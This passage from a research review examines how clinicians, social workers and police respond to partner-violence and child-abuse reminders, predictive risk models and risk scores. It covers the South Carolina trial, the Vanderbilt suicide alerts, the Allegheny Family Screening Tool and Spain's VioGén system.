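The 20-point rise in screening is also less reliable than it looks. The pandemic cut the trial from a planned 28 clinics to 15 and shortened the period without the reminder, and the researchers registered the trial only after it had ended. Their published model adjusts for patient characteristics and clinic but lists no adjustment for date. In a stepped-wedge trial, visits without the new system come mostly at the start, and this trial started in the first winter of the pandemic. Some of the improvement may therefore be clinics getting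 back to normal. That would help explain why nurses also completed the checklist more often, although the reminder was for a different task. Alternatively, training for the new system may have made them more conscientious about both tasks.

### From the reminder to the hotline

The final report also shows how few visits ended with a woman accepting help.

| Stage | Visits |
|---|---|
| Private questionnaire due | 34,157 |
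| Woman completed it | 9,707 |
| Positive result | 144 |
| Woman completed the danger questions | 125 |
| Doctor used the form | 63 |
| Doctor offered a call to a national hotline | 42 |
| Woman accepted the call | 4 |

By far the largest loss came at the start. At the same rate, the other 24,450 visits would have produced about 360 more positive results, though many would have come from the same women. The published figures do not distinguish visits where the assistant ignored the reminder from those where the woman declined the questionnaire or her partner would not leave the room.

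The women who were not screened included many of those most likely to need help. Women with public insurance were 10% less likely to be screened than those with private insurance, but almost twice as likely to report abuse when they answered the questionnaire. Divorced or separated women were 7% less likely to be screened than married women, but about eight times as likely to report abuse.

The next large loss was among the doctors. Lenert and Rheingold write that almost all of them complied with the pop-up, but they used the form it led to in only half of the visits. Of the 111 women who answered the danger questions, 55 were at very high risk. The records don't show whether a doctor who left the form empty talked to the woman anyway or dismissed the message and moved on. Time may have been a factor, although most of the doctors who recorded how long the counselling took put it at 15 minutes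 or less.

The final drop-off had little to do with staff, because 38 of the 42 women offered the hotline call declined it. Lenert told the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ), which funded the work, that most patients need more time and support before they are ready to act. Some may also have preferred to call from somewhere else, or may already have had help. The four calls reflect what women wanted at the clinic that day and are a poor measure of whether the conversation was useful. Doctors recorded confirmed abuse in 26 visits and advice on preventing injury in 36.

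The clinics introduced the reminder, the private questionnaire, the danger questions, the doctor's form and staff training as one package, with technical staff on site for the first week. The trial therefore cannot show whether the reminder would have worked with the old checklist alone, or whether the questionnaire would have found as many women without a reminder. It also cannot show the effect of the doctor's form, because no group of doctors received positive results without it. A trial that gave some clinics only the reminder and others only the questionnaire could separate the effects of those two.

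### Thirteen clinics without a reminder

Staff can also ask less often over time. Clark, Renner and colleagues (2021), in *Longitudinal trends in screening males and females for intimate partner violence*, studied 13 clinics in a health system in the American Midwest. Staff were supposed to ask every adult, men included, four questions about partner violence at least once every three months. The questions were in the electronic record and training was compulsory, but staff got no pop-up when a patient was due. The average screening rate was 31% in February 2017 and February 2018, and 16% in February 2019.

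The clinics behind this average differed widely. Among non-Hispanic white women, the rate fell from 58% in 2018 to zero in 2019 in neurology, and from 52% to 6% in rheumatology. Over the same year it rose from 25% to 47% in family practice and from 27% to 45% in internal medicine. So the rate recovered in general clinics, where asking about home life is probably a more normal part of the job, while several specialist clinics almost stopped asking.

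Clark and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to staff turnover and less retraining. They add that these questions were probably the most time-consuming of the many assessments nursing staff had to complete. There was no alert, so the decline cannot be due to alert fatigue, in which staff become less attentive to alerts that are too frequent or too often useless. A reminder might have helped new staff who had missed the training. But the South Carolina trial does not show whether a reminder keeps working, because it reports a single rate for the whole period. Its first five clinics used the system for more than two years, so their year-by-year rates would be worth publishing.

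### Models that suspect abuse in one patient

Reminders prompt staff to spend the same effort on every patient. The hospital models mentioned earlier are meant to direct that effort. They come from Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, and were trained on the records of a domestic abuse centre's patients and a comparison group. Gu, Villalobos Carballo and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging multimodal machine learning for accurate risk identification of intimate partner violence*, built them from diagnoses, medication, past visits, X-rays and doctors' notes. They removed diagnoses of abuse and the stated reason for the scan from each radiology report, so that the models could not rely on abuse already recorded there.

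The model that combined tables and notes did best, with an AUC of 0.88. Its AUC was 0.82 at a second hospital in the group, and 0.84 among women who had an abuse-related diagnosis but had never gone to the centre. The last result matters because women who seek help may differ from those who don't. *AI tool predicts patients at risk of intimate partner violence* (2026), a summary from the US National Institutes of Health, which helped fund the work, mistakenly calls the model 88% accurate. The AUC measures how well the model ranks patients, not the share it classifies correctly.

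The combined model flagged 80.6% of the women before they enrolled at the centre, by an average of 3.68 years. These lead times are hard to interpret because nobody knows when the abuse began. Gu and colleagues labelled every visit by a woman who later enrolled as a case of abuse, including visits years earlier. The models may partly be detecting lasting conditions that make abuse more likely, such as mental illness or living in a deprived area. They also made a new prediction each day a patient had contact with the hospital, and the earliest flag counted as the detection. A woman with many visits therefore had many chances to be flagged, whether or not anyone was abusing her. To judge the lead times, a hospital would need to know how many comparison patients the model also flagged at least once.

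At the chosen threshold, sensitivity and specificity were both above 73%. If both were exactly 73%, and 59 out of every 1,000 women suffered partner violence in a year, the model would flag 43 of those 59 and 254 of the other 941. About one flag in seven would be correct, compared with three in ten in the study, where abused women made up 14% of the patients. Some of the flags counted as false would be correct too, since the comparison group probably includes abused women who had never told a doctor about the abuse. But a clinic would still get alerts about 30% of its female patients, which is not much more selective than a reminder to ask everyone. A higher threshold would produce fewer alerts but miss more abused women.

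It is unclear whether any clinician is using these models with patients. Gu and colleagues and NIH's *Researchers develop AI tool to predict patients at risk* both describe a tool inside the medical record as a plan, and Gu and colleagues write that the models need testing on ordinary patients first. Mass General Brigham quotes the lead researcher, Bharti Khurana, calling the work "proof of concept". The hospital group also has related software called AIRS, which it describes in *AI & Preventing Domestic Violence*. *This AI tool could help curb domestic violence*, an article reposted by the Lifeboat Foundation, reports that AIRS was already running in the emergency rooms of Brigham and Women's Hospital and in nearby primary care, and that a Californian health system was evaluating it. AIRS may be a separate version of the models, or the rollout may have been a limited trial. Neither article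 on AIRS gives figures on what clinicians did with its results.

The few studies of clinicians' views concern simpler tools. Rossi, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Clinical Decision Support Tool for Intimate Partner Violence Screening*, showed a prototype to six doctors at a women's clinic for US veterans. The prototype uses fixed rules to lead the doctor from the screening questions to a suggested response. The doctors said it made them more confident, but several found it too long for high-risk patients, with whom doctors most need help. Five of the 11 doctors invited did not take part, and those who did may have been more interested. Walls, Yeterian and colleagues (2026), in *Clinicians' Decisions to Screen for Intimate Partner Violence Use and Experience*, interviewed 19 clinicians who treat veterans about how they decided whom to screen, as part of a trial of screening questions that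 included no predictive alert.

### Pop-ups against silent flags

The closest thing to a test of how clinicians respond to a predictive alert is a randomised trial on suicide at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee, reported in *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening* (Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues, 2025). A model that estimates the chance of a suicide attempt within 30 days flagged 596 of 7,732 visits (8%) to three kinds of neurology clinic. In a random half of the flagged visits, a pop-up interrupted the clinician. In the rest, the words "elevated suicide risk score" appeared in a panel beside the patient's details.

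| | Pop-up | Silent flag |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged visits | 289 | 307 |
| Clinician decided to assess suicide risk | 121 (42%) | 12 (4%) |
| Clinician documented an assessment | 63 (22%) | 11 (4%) |

The silent flag was nearly useless. The pop-up did far better, but clinicians still did not choose to assess the patient in 58% of visits. In nearly half of the visits where they said they would, the notes contain no assessment. Some clinicians may have asked without writing it down, and others may have clicked that answer to dismiss the message. Anyone evaluating a partner violence alert should therefore be cautious about using clicks to measure how often clinicians assess patients.

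The clinicians also had little chance to learn that the alerts were worth acting on, because nearly every alert would have looked to them like a false alarm. The model put the average risk of a suicide attempt within a month at a little over 3%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients. The medical records showed none, although other hospitals may have treated some.

The silent reminder in South Carolina did much better than the silent flag at Vanderbilt, although the two looked similar on screen. The main difference was probably who received them. The South Carolina reminder was for one specific task and went to a medical assistant who followed a fixed routine before each appointment, while the Vanderbilt flag went to a specialist who was about to discuss a tremor or memory loss.

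The drawback of a pop-up depends on how many others a clinician gets. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes*, a systematic review, cites an older estimate that clinicians override between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, a recent study, reports that override rates can still exceed 90% and warns that overriding can become a habit that leads clinicians to miss important alerts.

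A high override rate can have causes other than alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a review of nurses' workload, notes that an override may be a justified decision or a response to a duplicate message. The alert itself can also be faulty. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes a suicide alert that appeared because of an old diagnosis such as depression, regardless of why the patient was admitted, and gave nurses no way to act on it, so those who dismissed it were not necessarily careless.

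*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a study of British hospitals, offers somewhat better evidence of fatigue. Nurses who received more than 20 alerts a shift reported less vigilance, and overrode more alerts, than those who received fewer than 10. But vigilance was self-reported, and the study compared different nurses, so busy wards may have both generated more alerts and tired nurses more.

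Hospital managers may not notice when an alert has stopped being useful. In *Qualitative Study of Inpatient Hospital Medicine Interruptive Alerts and Clinical Decision Support*, administrators counted an alert as successful if it worked as designed and helped the hospital comply with regulations. The clinicians who received the alerts wanted them to change treatment and improve results for patients.

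### Child abuse alerts in emergency departments

Child abuse alerts are more like partner violence alerts than drug allergy alerts are, because a clinician who raises abuse has to start a difficult conversation. In *Disseminating child abuse clinical decision support among commercial electronic health records*, Feldstein, Barata and colleagues (2023) describe introducing similar alerts for child abuse at two American health systems. Fixed rules triggered an alert after a worrying answer on a nurse's screening form, certain complaints on arrival or an order for certain X-rays. The doctor could then open a prepared list of recommended tests.

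Before the launch, just over 70% of the clinicians who answered a survey at each health system were looking forward to it. Four months later, 81% at the University of Wisconsin wanted to keep the alerts, compared with 3% at Northwell Health in New York. Clinicians at Wisconsin used the list of tests for more than half of the children whose injuries called for it, while those at Northwell used it 23 times in ten months, among nearly 48,000 children.

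Timing explains part of the difference. Northwell's software could not show the alert until the doctor began writing up the visit, often after examining the child. The alert did not interrupt the doctor or link directly to the tests. But 71% of Northwell's respondents also disagreed with the recommended tests, an objection nobody had raised in the meetings before the launch, and some distrusted the child protection service. A better alert would not have solved either problem. Survey response rates were low at Wisconsin and, before the launch, at Northwell, but that alone is unlikely to explain the gap between 81% and 3%.

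At Wisconsin, the share of children whom staff reported to child protection rose from 0.6% before the launch to 0.9% after it. The researchers did not check whether the extra reports were justified. Doctors did not carry out the recommended tests more consistently after the launch. They completed all of them, or had good reason not to, in 75% of the relevant cases, compared with 80% before.

Interest in an alert may also fade. For *Barriers to Adoption of a Child-Abuse Clinical Decision Support System*, Peterson, Yealy and colleagues (2024) surveyed staff in 19 emergency departments around Pittsburgh three years after a similar system launched. Of the 71 who gave usable answers, 38% could not recall ever seeing an alert and 69% did not know what its icon meant. Most still thought the system raised awareness, but 22% felt it limited their ability to make independent decisions. One wrote that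 staff already had "pop-up fatigue" and that "this can just be one more".

This alert was too rare to tire staff by itself, but they were tired of all the other pop-ups. The departments saw about 30,000 children a year, or roughly 150 for each of the 196 clinicians invited to take the survey. If 3.5% of the visits triggered an alert, as at Wisconsin, each clinician would get about five a year. A partner violence alert would have the same problem, however carefully its designers limited it, because staff would see it alongside the drug warnings.

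Yale researchers have built an alert that scans doctors' notes for suspicious injuries in infants. In *Developing and Testing the Usability*, Thomas, Asnes and colleagues (2024) report how easy the alert was to use, but they did not test whether it changed care.

### What differs when the patient is an abused adult

The findings on timing and interruption probably apply to partner violence alerts too, since any alert that appears after the examination is too late and a silent flag is easy to miss. But acting on a partner violence alert depends more on the patient. The doctor has to get the woman alone, ask her about violence, and rely on her to answer truthfully and to want help. A doctor who accepts a drug warning can change the prescription in seconds, and an emergency doctor who suspects child abuse can order X-rays and report the case to child protection without waiting for the child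 to say anything.

If a woman's husband is sitting beside her, the safest response to a pop-up about partner violence is for the doctor to close it at once and find a reason to see her alone later. The hospital's software would record this as an ignored alert, so judging doctors by how often they override alerts would push them to ask at the wrong moment. The hospital should instead let doctors postpone the alert, and should check whether they came back to it.

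The husband might read the screen, or see the result later on his wife's phone or patient account, or on an insurance statement. The South Carolina team kept the results in a hidden part of the record and let doctors log their counselling time without billing for it. The 13-clinic programme left the answers out of the printed summary that patients took home. However, a doctor at the next visit may not know that the hidden information exists. The South Carolina team solved this with another blocking pop-up on return visits, which puts the warning back on a screen that a partner could see. Lenert and colleagues found no safety or privacy concerns in the doctors' notes, but those notes might not include a man's reaction at home.

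A predictive alert makes this harder because it would add a suspicion of abuse to a woman's record before she had said anything, and perhaps against her wishes. In South Carolina, the record held a positive result only because the woman had chosen to disclose abuse. Gu and colleagues accept that their tool would need safeguards so that clinicians do not press women to disclose.

### When no alert appears

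Doctors who grow used to alerts may stop asking women about violence when no alert appears. None of the partner violence studies described here tested this. In South Carolina, a negative answer switched the reminder off for a year, though a relationship can become violent within a month. The trial did not measure whether doctors asked those women about violence during that year.

*Use of a violence risk prediction tool (Oxford Mental Illness and Violence)* reports that some clinicians in services for psychosis valued having a patient's low risk confirmed. The tool estimates the chance that the patient will be violent. The study did not check whether reassured clinicians became less careful.

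At Wisconsin, staff reported 0.26% of the children who had triggered no alert, and 28 of the 7,006 whose screening form was negative, so they did not treat the lack of an alert as proof that a child was safe. But they might have reported more of these children before the alerts existed. Feldstein and colleagues worked out which earlier patients would have triggered an alert, so they could compare reports about the other children before and after the launch. The comparison would be imperfect because the nurse's screening form was new.

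The Vanderbilt trial contains a more worrying hint that pop-ups may make clinicians less likely to assess patients without one. A year before the trial began, clinicians in the same clinics had documented a suicide assessment in 64 of 832 visits (8%) by patients with similar scores. During the trial, the figure was 4% for patients with only a silent flag. The same clinicians were seeing pop-ups for other patients, and may have assumed that a patient without one was fine. But the drop may only reflect how assessments were counted. The earlier figure comes from a search of all the notes, whereas the 11 documented assessments in the silent group all come from the 12 visits in which the clinician had clicked to say they would assess the patient. If the trial missed clinicians who asked without clicking, the two figures are not comparable. Walsh and colleagues report no results for the 7,136 visits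 that the model did not flag at all.

How much this would matter for partner violence depends on how often clinicians respond to the alerts they do get. Suppose a clinic asks 45% of its female patients about partner violence, and so reaches about 27 of the 59 abused women in every 1,000. It then installs a model that flags 43 of the 59. If staff ask 65% of flagged women and 20% of the rest, they reach about 31. If they ask only 42% of flagged women, the rate at which Vanderbilt's clinicians responded to pop-ups, and still 20% of the rest, they reach about 21. In both cases, staff ask only 20% of the 16 abused women the model missed, down from 45%.

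When a hospital introduces a model, it could switch the alerts on in some clinics before others, in random order, and count how often staff ask unflagged women about partner violence before and after the switch. In clinics still waiting for alerts, the model would have to run with its results hidden from staff, so that researchers could identify unflagged women by the same definition throughout.

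## How social workers respond to risk scores

Social workers often learn about partner violence from another agency. Police send them a case with a risk grade already attached, or a computer system lets them look one up. There appears to be no published study of how they respond to an automated partner violence score. The closest well-measured case is a child protection office in Pennsylvania, where a software fault showed staff some wrong scores, which let researchers check whether staff followed the scores they saw.

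### Police grades in British social services

In England and Wales, the risk grade a police officer gives using the DASH checklist affects what many other services offer. Research in Practice's *Policing, child protection and domestic violence and abuse (DVA)*, a literature review, explains that schemes to make a victim's home more secure typically take only people graded high risk. In West Yorkshire, police must refer a family to children's social care if the grade is high, and in several other situations, such as when a child was injured or made the emergency call.

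Social workers may not know how the officer reached a risk grade. Researchers compared 59 local child safeguarding policies in 2021 and found that about a third did not name the risk tool. Some grades also reflect the workload of other agencies. In 2017, police inspectors found that some forces had lowered cases from high to medium risk to avoid overloading MARACs, the multi-agency meetings on high-risk cases. A social worker who later read one of those files would have had little reason to suspect this.

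Police and social workers can also draw opposite conclusions from the same facts. Police tend to treat a recent separation as a warning sign because violence often continues or gets worse afterwards, while children's social workers may see it as the outcome they wanted. If an officer grades a woman high risk because she has just left her husband, the case may reach a social worker who thinks the family is now safer.

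In one example from the review, an independent domestic violence adviser, who supports victims, told researchers that some cases graded standard plainly shouldn't have been. The adviser had read the details and disagreed with the grade, which is the opposite of automation bias. But standard cases could take a couple of weeks to arrive, and the adviser described medium cases that needed an immediate call and had arrived a week and a half after the incident. Nobody seems to have counted how often advisers or social workers disagree with a police grade, or studied what they do when they disagree.

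### Social workers' access to VioGén

Spanish social workers can look up a woman's risk level in VioGén themselves, and the Interior Ministry signs agreements with regional governments to connect their staff to the system. The Ministerio del Interior's *Resolución de 3 de junio de 2025, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2025) sets out the agreement with Andalusia, which promises to encourage its VioGén users to consult the system and to enter information that could help protect women. The Ministerio del Interior's *Resolución de 6 de febrero de 2024, de la Secretaría General Técnica* (2024) contains a similar agreement, signed by the councillor for health and social services of Ceuta, a Spanish city in North Africa.

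Neither agreement provides money, and only the Andalusian one commits the region to train its professionals. Both let the ministry remove users who have not logged in for more than a year. Together with the promise to encourage use, this rule suggests that the ministry expects some accounts to go unused, though it may be routine security.

The Ministerio del Interior's *Sistema de seguimiento integral en los casos de Violencia de Género* (2025) lists 87% of Andalusia's active cases as low risk at the end of October 2025, close to the national share. It is unknown whether a low risk level reassures social workers. They may know something that the police do not, such as that the man has moved back in, and they can enter it in the system.

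The agreements require the ministry to audit who uses the system, so it should already have records that researchers could use to check how often social workers open a file after police raise a woman's risk level. Regional records might then show whether social workers contacted these women sooner than women whose level had stayed the same.

### The Allegheny Family Screening Tool

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has used a risk score for calls about children since August 2016. When someone such as a teacher or relative phones the county's hotline, a call screener takes the details, looks up the family in county records and recommends whether to investigate. A supervisor makes the final decision. The law requires the county to investigate some calls, including those about bodily injury or sexual abuse, but the county can choose whether to investigate many others.

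*Summarizing Recent Research on Predictive Risk Models in Child Welfare* (Allegheny County Department of Human Services, 2024) describes the Allegheny Family Screening Tool. Its developers trained the model on nearly 77,000 referrals from 2010 to 2014, using about 800 kinds of information from county records, such as earlier reports to child welfare. The first version predicted whether a judge would order a child's removal from home within two years and whether someone would report the child again. The developers later dropped the second prediction because a high score could reflect something other than serious abuse or neglect.

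The software turned each prediction into a score from 1 to 20 and showed the screener the highest score for any child in the family. If any child scored 18 or more for removal, the screen also showed a "mandatory" label. Staff could still decide not to investigate, but only with a supervisor's approval.

### The fault that showed wrong scores

After the launch, it emerged that some database queries had been returning zero instead of the real figure, such as a count of past events, so the software had shown scores that were too high or too low for some families. Most errors were small, but some moved a family across the threshold for the "mandatory" label. No ethics board would let researchers deliberately show staff wrong scores about real children, so the fault gave them a rare chance to study how staff respond to such scores.

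De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, compared the scores that staff saw with the scores that the model should have produced. They used calls from January 2015 to December 2017, with the launch about halfway through that period. They excluded calls that the county had to investigate by law and families already under investigation, which left 11,802 referrals.

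After staff began using the tool, they investigated more of the families with the highest correct scores and fewer of those with low and moderate scores. They still investigated about 45% of referrals overall, probably because the county investigates as many as it has staff for.

| Group of families | Share investigated |
|---|---|
| Correct score called for the "mandatory" label, before the tool | 58% |
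| Correct score called for the label, after the tool | 71% |
| Screen showed the label, rightly or wrongly | 66% |
| Screen showed the label by mistake | 57% |

Staff overrode 34% of all "mandatory" labels and 43% of the wrong ones. The 34% includes the wrong labels, so the rate for correct labels must have been below 34%. Staff were more likely to override a label when it was wrong, even though overriding it took extra work.

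The wrong labels probably still had some influence. Before the tool was introduced, staff investigated 58% of families whose correct scores put them in the top group. Afterwards, they investigated 57% of families wrongly labelled as belonging to it. These families had lower correct scores, so their rate should have been lower if the label had made no difference. De-Arteaga and colleagues do not make this comparison, which is rough because the wrongly labelled families may have scored just below the cutoff, or the calls about them may have been unusually worrying.

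Staff were better at noticing when a score was too low than when it was too high. Among families shown a score from 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30% of the rest. They investigated families who should have had the "mandatory" label about as often when it was missing as when it was shown, even if the removal score was more than 12 points too low. They also investigated around 30% of families shown the lowest scores. The top band was the only one in which they clearly tended to correct scores that were too high.

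The investigators' findings support these decisions. Among investigated families with a displayed score of 11 to 15, investigators opened a case for more than half of those whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Investigators never see the score, so it could not have influenced them directly.

### How much the fault can prove

The study shows that staff kept using other evidence, which someone with automation bias fails to do, but it does not show that they could tell a wrong score from a right one. A screener who heard an alarming call and read a long history in the county's records would have wanted to investigate whatever the score was. Because the correct score came from the same records, the screener's decision would match the correct score more closely than the wrong one, even if the screener never noticed the error.

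The "correct" scores are also imperfect because the researchers recalculated them after some records had changed, such as when the county had identified a different person as the abuser. Investigations can reveal such facts, so some families may have received a higher recalculated score because staff had investigated them. That would make staff look better at spotting understated risk than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes affected the scores much less than the fault did. They are probably right, but the effects of the missing data and the later updates are hard to separate completely.

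Even a correctly calculated score is only the model's estimate. A family with a score of 19 may be safe, and staff who declined to investigate may have known why the family was safe.

The staff had also learned the job before the tool existed, so they knew how to read the raw records. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well, but nobody has repeated the test with later hires.

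### What staff told researchers

Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare*, spent about 37.5 hours in the same office and interviewed nine call screeners and four supervisors. They found that how much staff relied on the score depended on what they knew about the family that was not in the model's data, and on what they believed the model could do. Staff also knew that the model estimates the chance of removal over two years, while they have to decide whether the current allegation needs an investigation.

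According to the county's own summary of the interviews, few staff knew which information went into the score or how much weight it had, and some ran the tool again with slightly different data to find out. Some felt pressure to follow the score or were reluctant to do the extra work of disagreeing with it. Staff overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, but some may therefore have followed labels they doubted.

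The researchers saw only seven screener recommendations and 14 supervisor decisions that involved the tool, enough to learn what kinds of reasons staff have but not how common each one is. The override rate is also uncertain. De-Arteaga and colleagues found that supervisors overrode a third of the "mandatory" labels, but the county cites an earlier study in which they overrode about a quarter.

### The dispute over racial gaps

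In another 2022 study, led by Hao-Fei Cheng, many of the same researchers examined the office's decision records and concluded that staff had reduced a gap between Black and white children that the tool's decisions alone would have produced. The county objected that they had used the wrong data and that some identity numbers in it covered more than one child. It sent them a new file, and Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues (2022) repeated the analysis in *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"*. The number of children in the data fell from 51,750 to 35,697.

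| | Tool alone | Staff using the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Black children investigated | 67.9% | 50.2% |
| White children investigated | 50.0% | 43.1% |
| Gap | 17.9 points | 7.1 points |

The main finding held in the second analysis, but the comparison of accuracy reversed. In the first analysis, the tool alone was right 51.0% of the time and staff 46.5%. In the second, staff were right 50.4% of the time and the tool 48.4%. Stapleton and colleagues sensibly stopped drawing any conclusion about which was more accurate. As with police protection, the decision whether to investigate also affects the outcome, since a judge is less likely to remove a child whose family nobody investigates.

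The "tool alone" gap is based on a hypothetical policy of investigating every child in the high-risk band. That policy would cover 58% of all children, well above the share staff chose to investigate, so the two columns do not compare equal numbers of investigations. The published figures imply that investigating only the children labelled "mandatory", who made up 26% of the total, would still produce a gap of 11.7 points. The researchers' choice of threshold is therefore unlikely to be the only reason the staff's gap was smaller.

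It is less clear whether staff were correcting the tool. Their gap was 7.8 points before the tool was introduced, almost the same as afterwards. They may have noticed unfair scores and rejected them, or they may have kept deciding much as before. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023), an ethnographic study from Wisconsin, calls it ironic that a tool meant to reduce call screeners' bias now depends on them to reduce its own. That reading fits the "tool alone" comparison but leaves out the possibility that staff had not changed much.

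The county prefers to compare staff who have the tool with staff who don't. It cites research in which the racial gap among the highest-scoring families fell from 10.6 to 1.8 points after the launch. The overall gap could still have stayed almost the same, because Black children had high scores more often and staff began to investigate more high-scoring families of both races.

*Better Together?* (2025) provides firmer evidence on the effect of access to a score, from a randomised trial in Colorado of a similar tool by the same developers. Teams of social workers discussed each family until they all agreed, and could choose whether to consult the score in their meetings. According to Allegheny County's review, the trial halved the Black–white gap in investigations. The trial tested whether having a score helped, and did not include deliberately wrong scores.

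### The tool in 2025 and 2026

The county has changed the rules since the fault. By April 2024, screeners saw the words "high-risk protocol" instead of a number for families with the highest scores, 18 to 20, if the household included a child under 16. For these families, the software selected an investigation by default. A "low-risk protocol" applied to scores of 1 to 12 if every child was at least seven, and its default was no investigation. Supervisors could change either default and, according to the county, regularly did.

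The low-risk default makes the older findings less reassuring. In 2016 and 2017, staff investigated around 30% of families with the lowest scores shown, and De-Arteaga and colleagues describe no rule discouraging this. Someone now has to override the software's default to investigate such a family. Staff could therefore miss some of the cases they used to catch, where the score understated the danger. The county could check this by publishing override rates for the two protocols separately.

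It is unclear whether the rules have changed again. An undated page from Allegheny County DHS describes the tool as in use since 2016. The department's *FY 2025-2026 Allegheny County Human Services Plan* (2025) reports 15,000 calls about children a year, many of them about a need such as housing rather than abuse, and aims to reduce involuntary services, including child protection. That aim gives the office a reason to override more high scores and accept more low ones, so its override rates could change even if its staff trusted the tool as much as before.

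### What carries over to partner violence

The Allegheny results are good evidence that professionals can still use their own judgement when given a score, even in a busy office with a rule that favours the score. Staff there overrode a third of the strongest flags. Spanish police reportedly leave VioGén's level unchanged about 95% of the time, but the two jobs are too different for the comparison to show that Spanish officers are more deferential.

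The biggest difference between Allegheny screeners and police officers using VioGén is the evidence they have besides the score. An Allegheny screener hears the allegation by phone and can open the county's records, while the software calculates the score separately. When the software wrongly counted a family's past reports as zero, the screener could still find the correct number in those records. VioGén calculates its risk level from the officer's own answers, so the officer has no separate record of a threat that the form has missed.

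Social workers who already know the woman are better able to doubt a low risk level, much like the Allegheny screener who had the records open. The Allegheny findings are therefore more encouraging for these social workers than for the police officer who takes the first complaint, and least encouraging for social workers who have never met the woman and see only the risk level.

Allegheny's decisions also pass through two people, a screener and a supervisor. The records do not show which of them corrected a wrong score, and either might have done worse alone. A Spanish officer can raise a risk level without a second person's review. In some British police forces, a second assessor checks only the cases that the first officer graded medium or high, so a case wrongly graded standard may not be reviewed.

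The Allegheny tool predicts a judge's decision, which the county always records, whereas intimate partner violence tools predict new assaults, which many women never report. The county can also investigate a family that objects, but an adviser can do little for a woman who does not want to talk.

Spain could repeat the Allegheny test if the ministry found that VioGén had scored some forms incorrectly. The ministry would recalculate the risk levels and check whether officers had raised the incorrect ones more often than the correct ones. Officers may not lower a level, so the test would work only for levels that were too low, which are the more dangerous errors.

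## Intrusive action after high-risk scores

High risk levels can be wrong too, and the harm depends on what professionals do next. An officer who phones a woman needlessly wastes ten minutes, but if a judge needlessly jails her husband, he may lose his job and home before trial.

### From a phone call to a prison cell

The main responses run roughly from the least to the most intrusive.

| Action | Cost if no violence was coming |
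|---|---|
| Calling the victim | A few minutes and some alarm, more if he overhears |
| Visiting the man unannounced | Embarrassment, and perhaps anger that he takes out on her |
| Referring the children to social services | Questions about the mother as well as the father |
| Excluding the man from the home | He loses his home for a time, and she may lose his income |
| Tagging him | Constant tracking, often with a device for her to carry too |
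| Detaining him before trial | He loses his liberty and probably his work |

Which actions are more intrusive depends on the person affected. Some mothers would much rather have their husband leave the house than have a social worker ask whether they can protect their children.

A little algebra shows why professionals can tolerate more false alarms at the top of the table than at the bottom. Suppose an action does good worth *B* when the alarm is true and harm worth *C* when it is false. If a share *p* of alarms are true, acting does more good than harm on average when

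*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*).

If a needless phone call does a hundredth as much harm as a useful one does good, calling is worthwhile once 1% of alarms are true. If a needless detention does half as much harm as a useful one does good, a third of alarms must be true. These values are invented, but in the Madrid study only 8.7% of the women whom VioGén placed at some risk complained again within three months, which is high enough to justify a phone call but far too low to justify detention. Courts also do more than weigh harms against benefits. A man has a right not to be imprisoned on a statistical chance, even if jailing a thousand men like him would do some good overall.

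Martínez Garay accepts VioGén's many false positives for police work because most of the measures help the woman. Her team thinks even the measures aimed at the man, such as asking for his weapons, do not directly and seriously restrict his rights. This is mostly fair, though at the higher risk levels police may also contact people around him, which could harm an innocent man's reputation.

Some governments have made the middle actions easier to take. Since January 2026, Queensland police have been able to order a person out of a home for up to 12 months without going to court, according to Mondaq's *Coercive Control And Domestic Violence Law Reforms In Qld*. The officer must reasonably believe that domestic violence has occurred and that someone needs immediate protection, and a supervisor must approve the order. The law doesn't require a risk score, but a high one could easily strengthen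 an officer's belief. The Queensland Government (2025) also announced a pilot of GPS trackers for high-risk offenders, in which a magistrate decides who must wear one. The pilot was to have room for 150 people by the end of 2025 and 500 by the end of 2028.

### The 846 detentions

VioGén's homicide scale can attach a "special relevance" notice to a case. In a poster based on the Valencia research, Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues worked out what would happen if judges detained every man whose case had this notice.

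1. Men killed about 53 women a year between 2014 and 2023, and about 16 of the women had complained to the police before.
2. The scale's published sensitivity is about 80%, so it would flag at most 13 of those 16 cases.
3. In the first nine months of 2024, an average of 10,956 active cases carried the notice, or about 11,000.
4. Dividing 11,000 by 13 gives 846 detentions for each killing prevented.

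The researchers call this unacceptable. They have no objection to giving the same 11,000 women more police protection, provided that there are enough officers.

The calculation divides the number of cases at one time (11,000) by the number of killings in a year (13). New cases keep arriving and old ones lose the notice, so more than 11,000 men would go to prison during the year. If the notice lasted six months on average, 22,000 men would each be detained for half a year, or about 1,700 men for each killing. The figure of 846 should therefore be read as the years of imprisonment for each killing prevented.

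The 80% figure is probably too high because it applies to the scale's published cut-off. The notice seems to have stricter criteria, so it must miss more killings. If it caught 40% of killings, the ratio would double to about 1,700 years of imprisonment.

Judicial reports that Martínez Garay cites also suggest a lower figure. In 2019, the scale's first year, it had flagged none of the women killed after a complaint. In 2020, it had flagged one of the six whose risk levels the reports give. If the scale caught 80%, a result this poor would occur about once in 600 times. Some of the six may have had only older assessments, so this isn't a fair test of the scale, but it doesn't support the 80% figure.

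The number of notices also fluctuates. It fell from 10,344 in January 2020 to 3,544 that June, rose to 10,203 by June 2022 and dropped to 7,419 four months later. The danger to women can hardly have changed that much, so the ministry had presumably changed how the system gives or removes the notice. The June 2020 count would give a ratio of 273 notices per killing based on 13 killings a year, or about 3,500 based on the one flagged killing that year.

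The researchers also assume that detention always works, but a man may kill after his release. On the other hand, some of the flagged men must already be in prison, so judges would have to order fewer than 11,000 new detentions.

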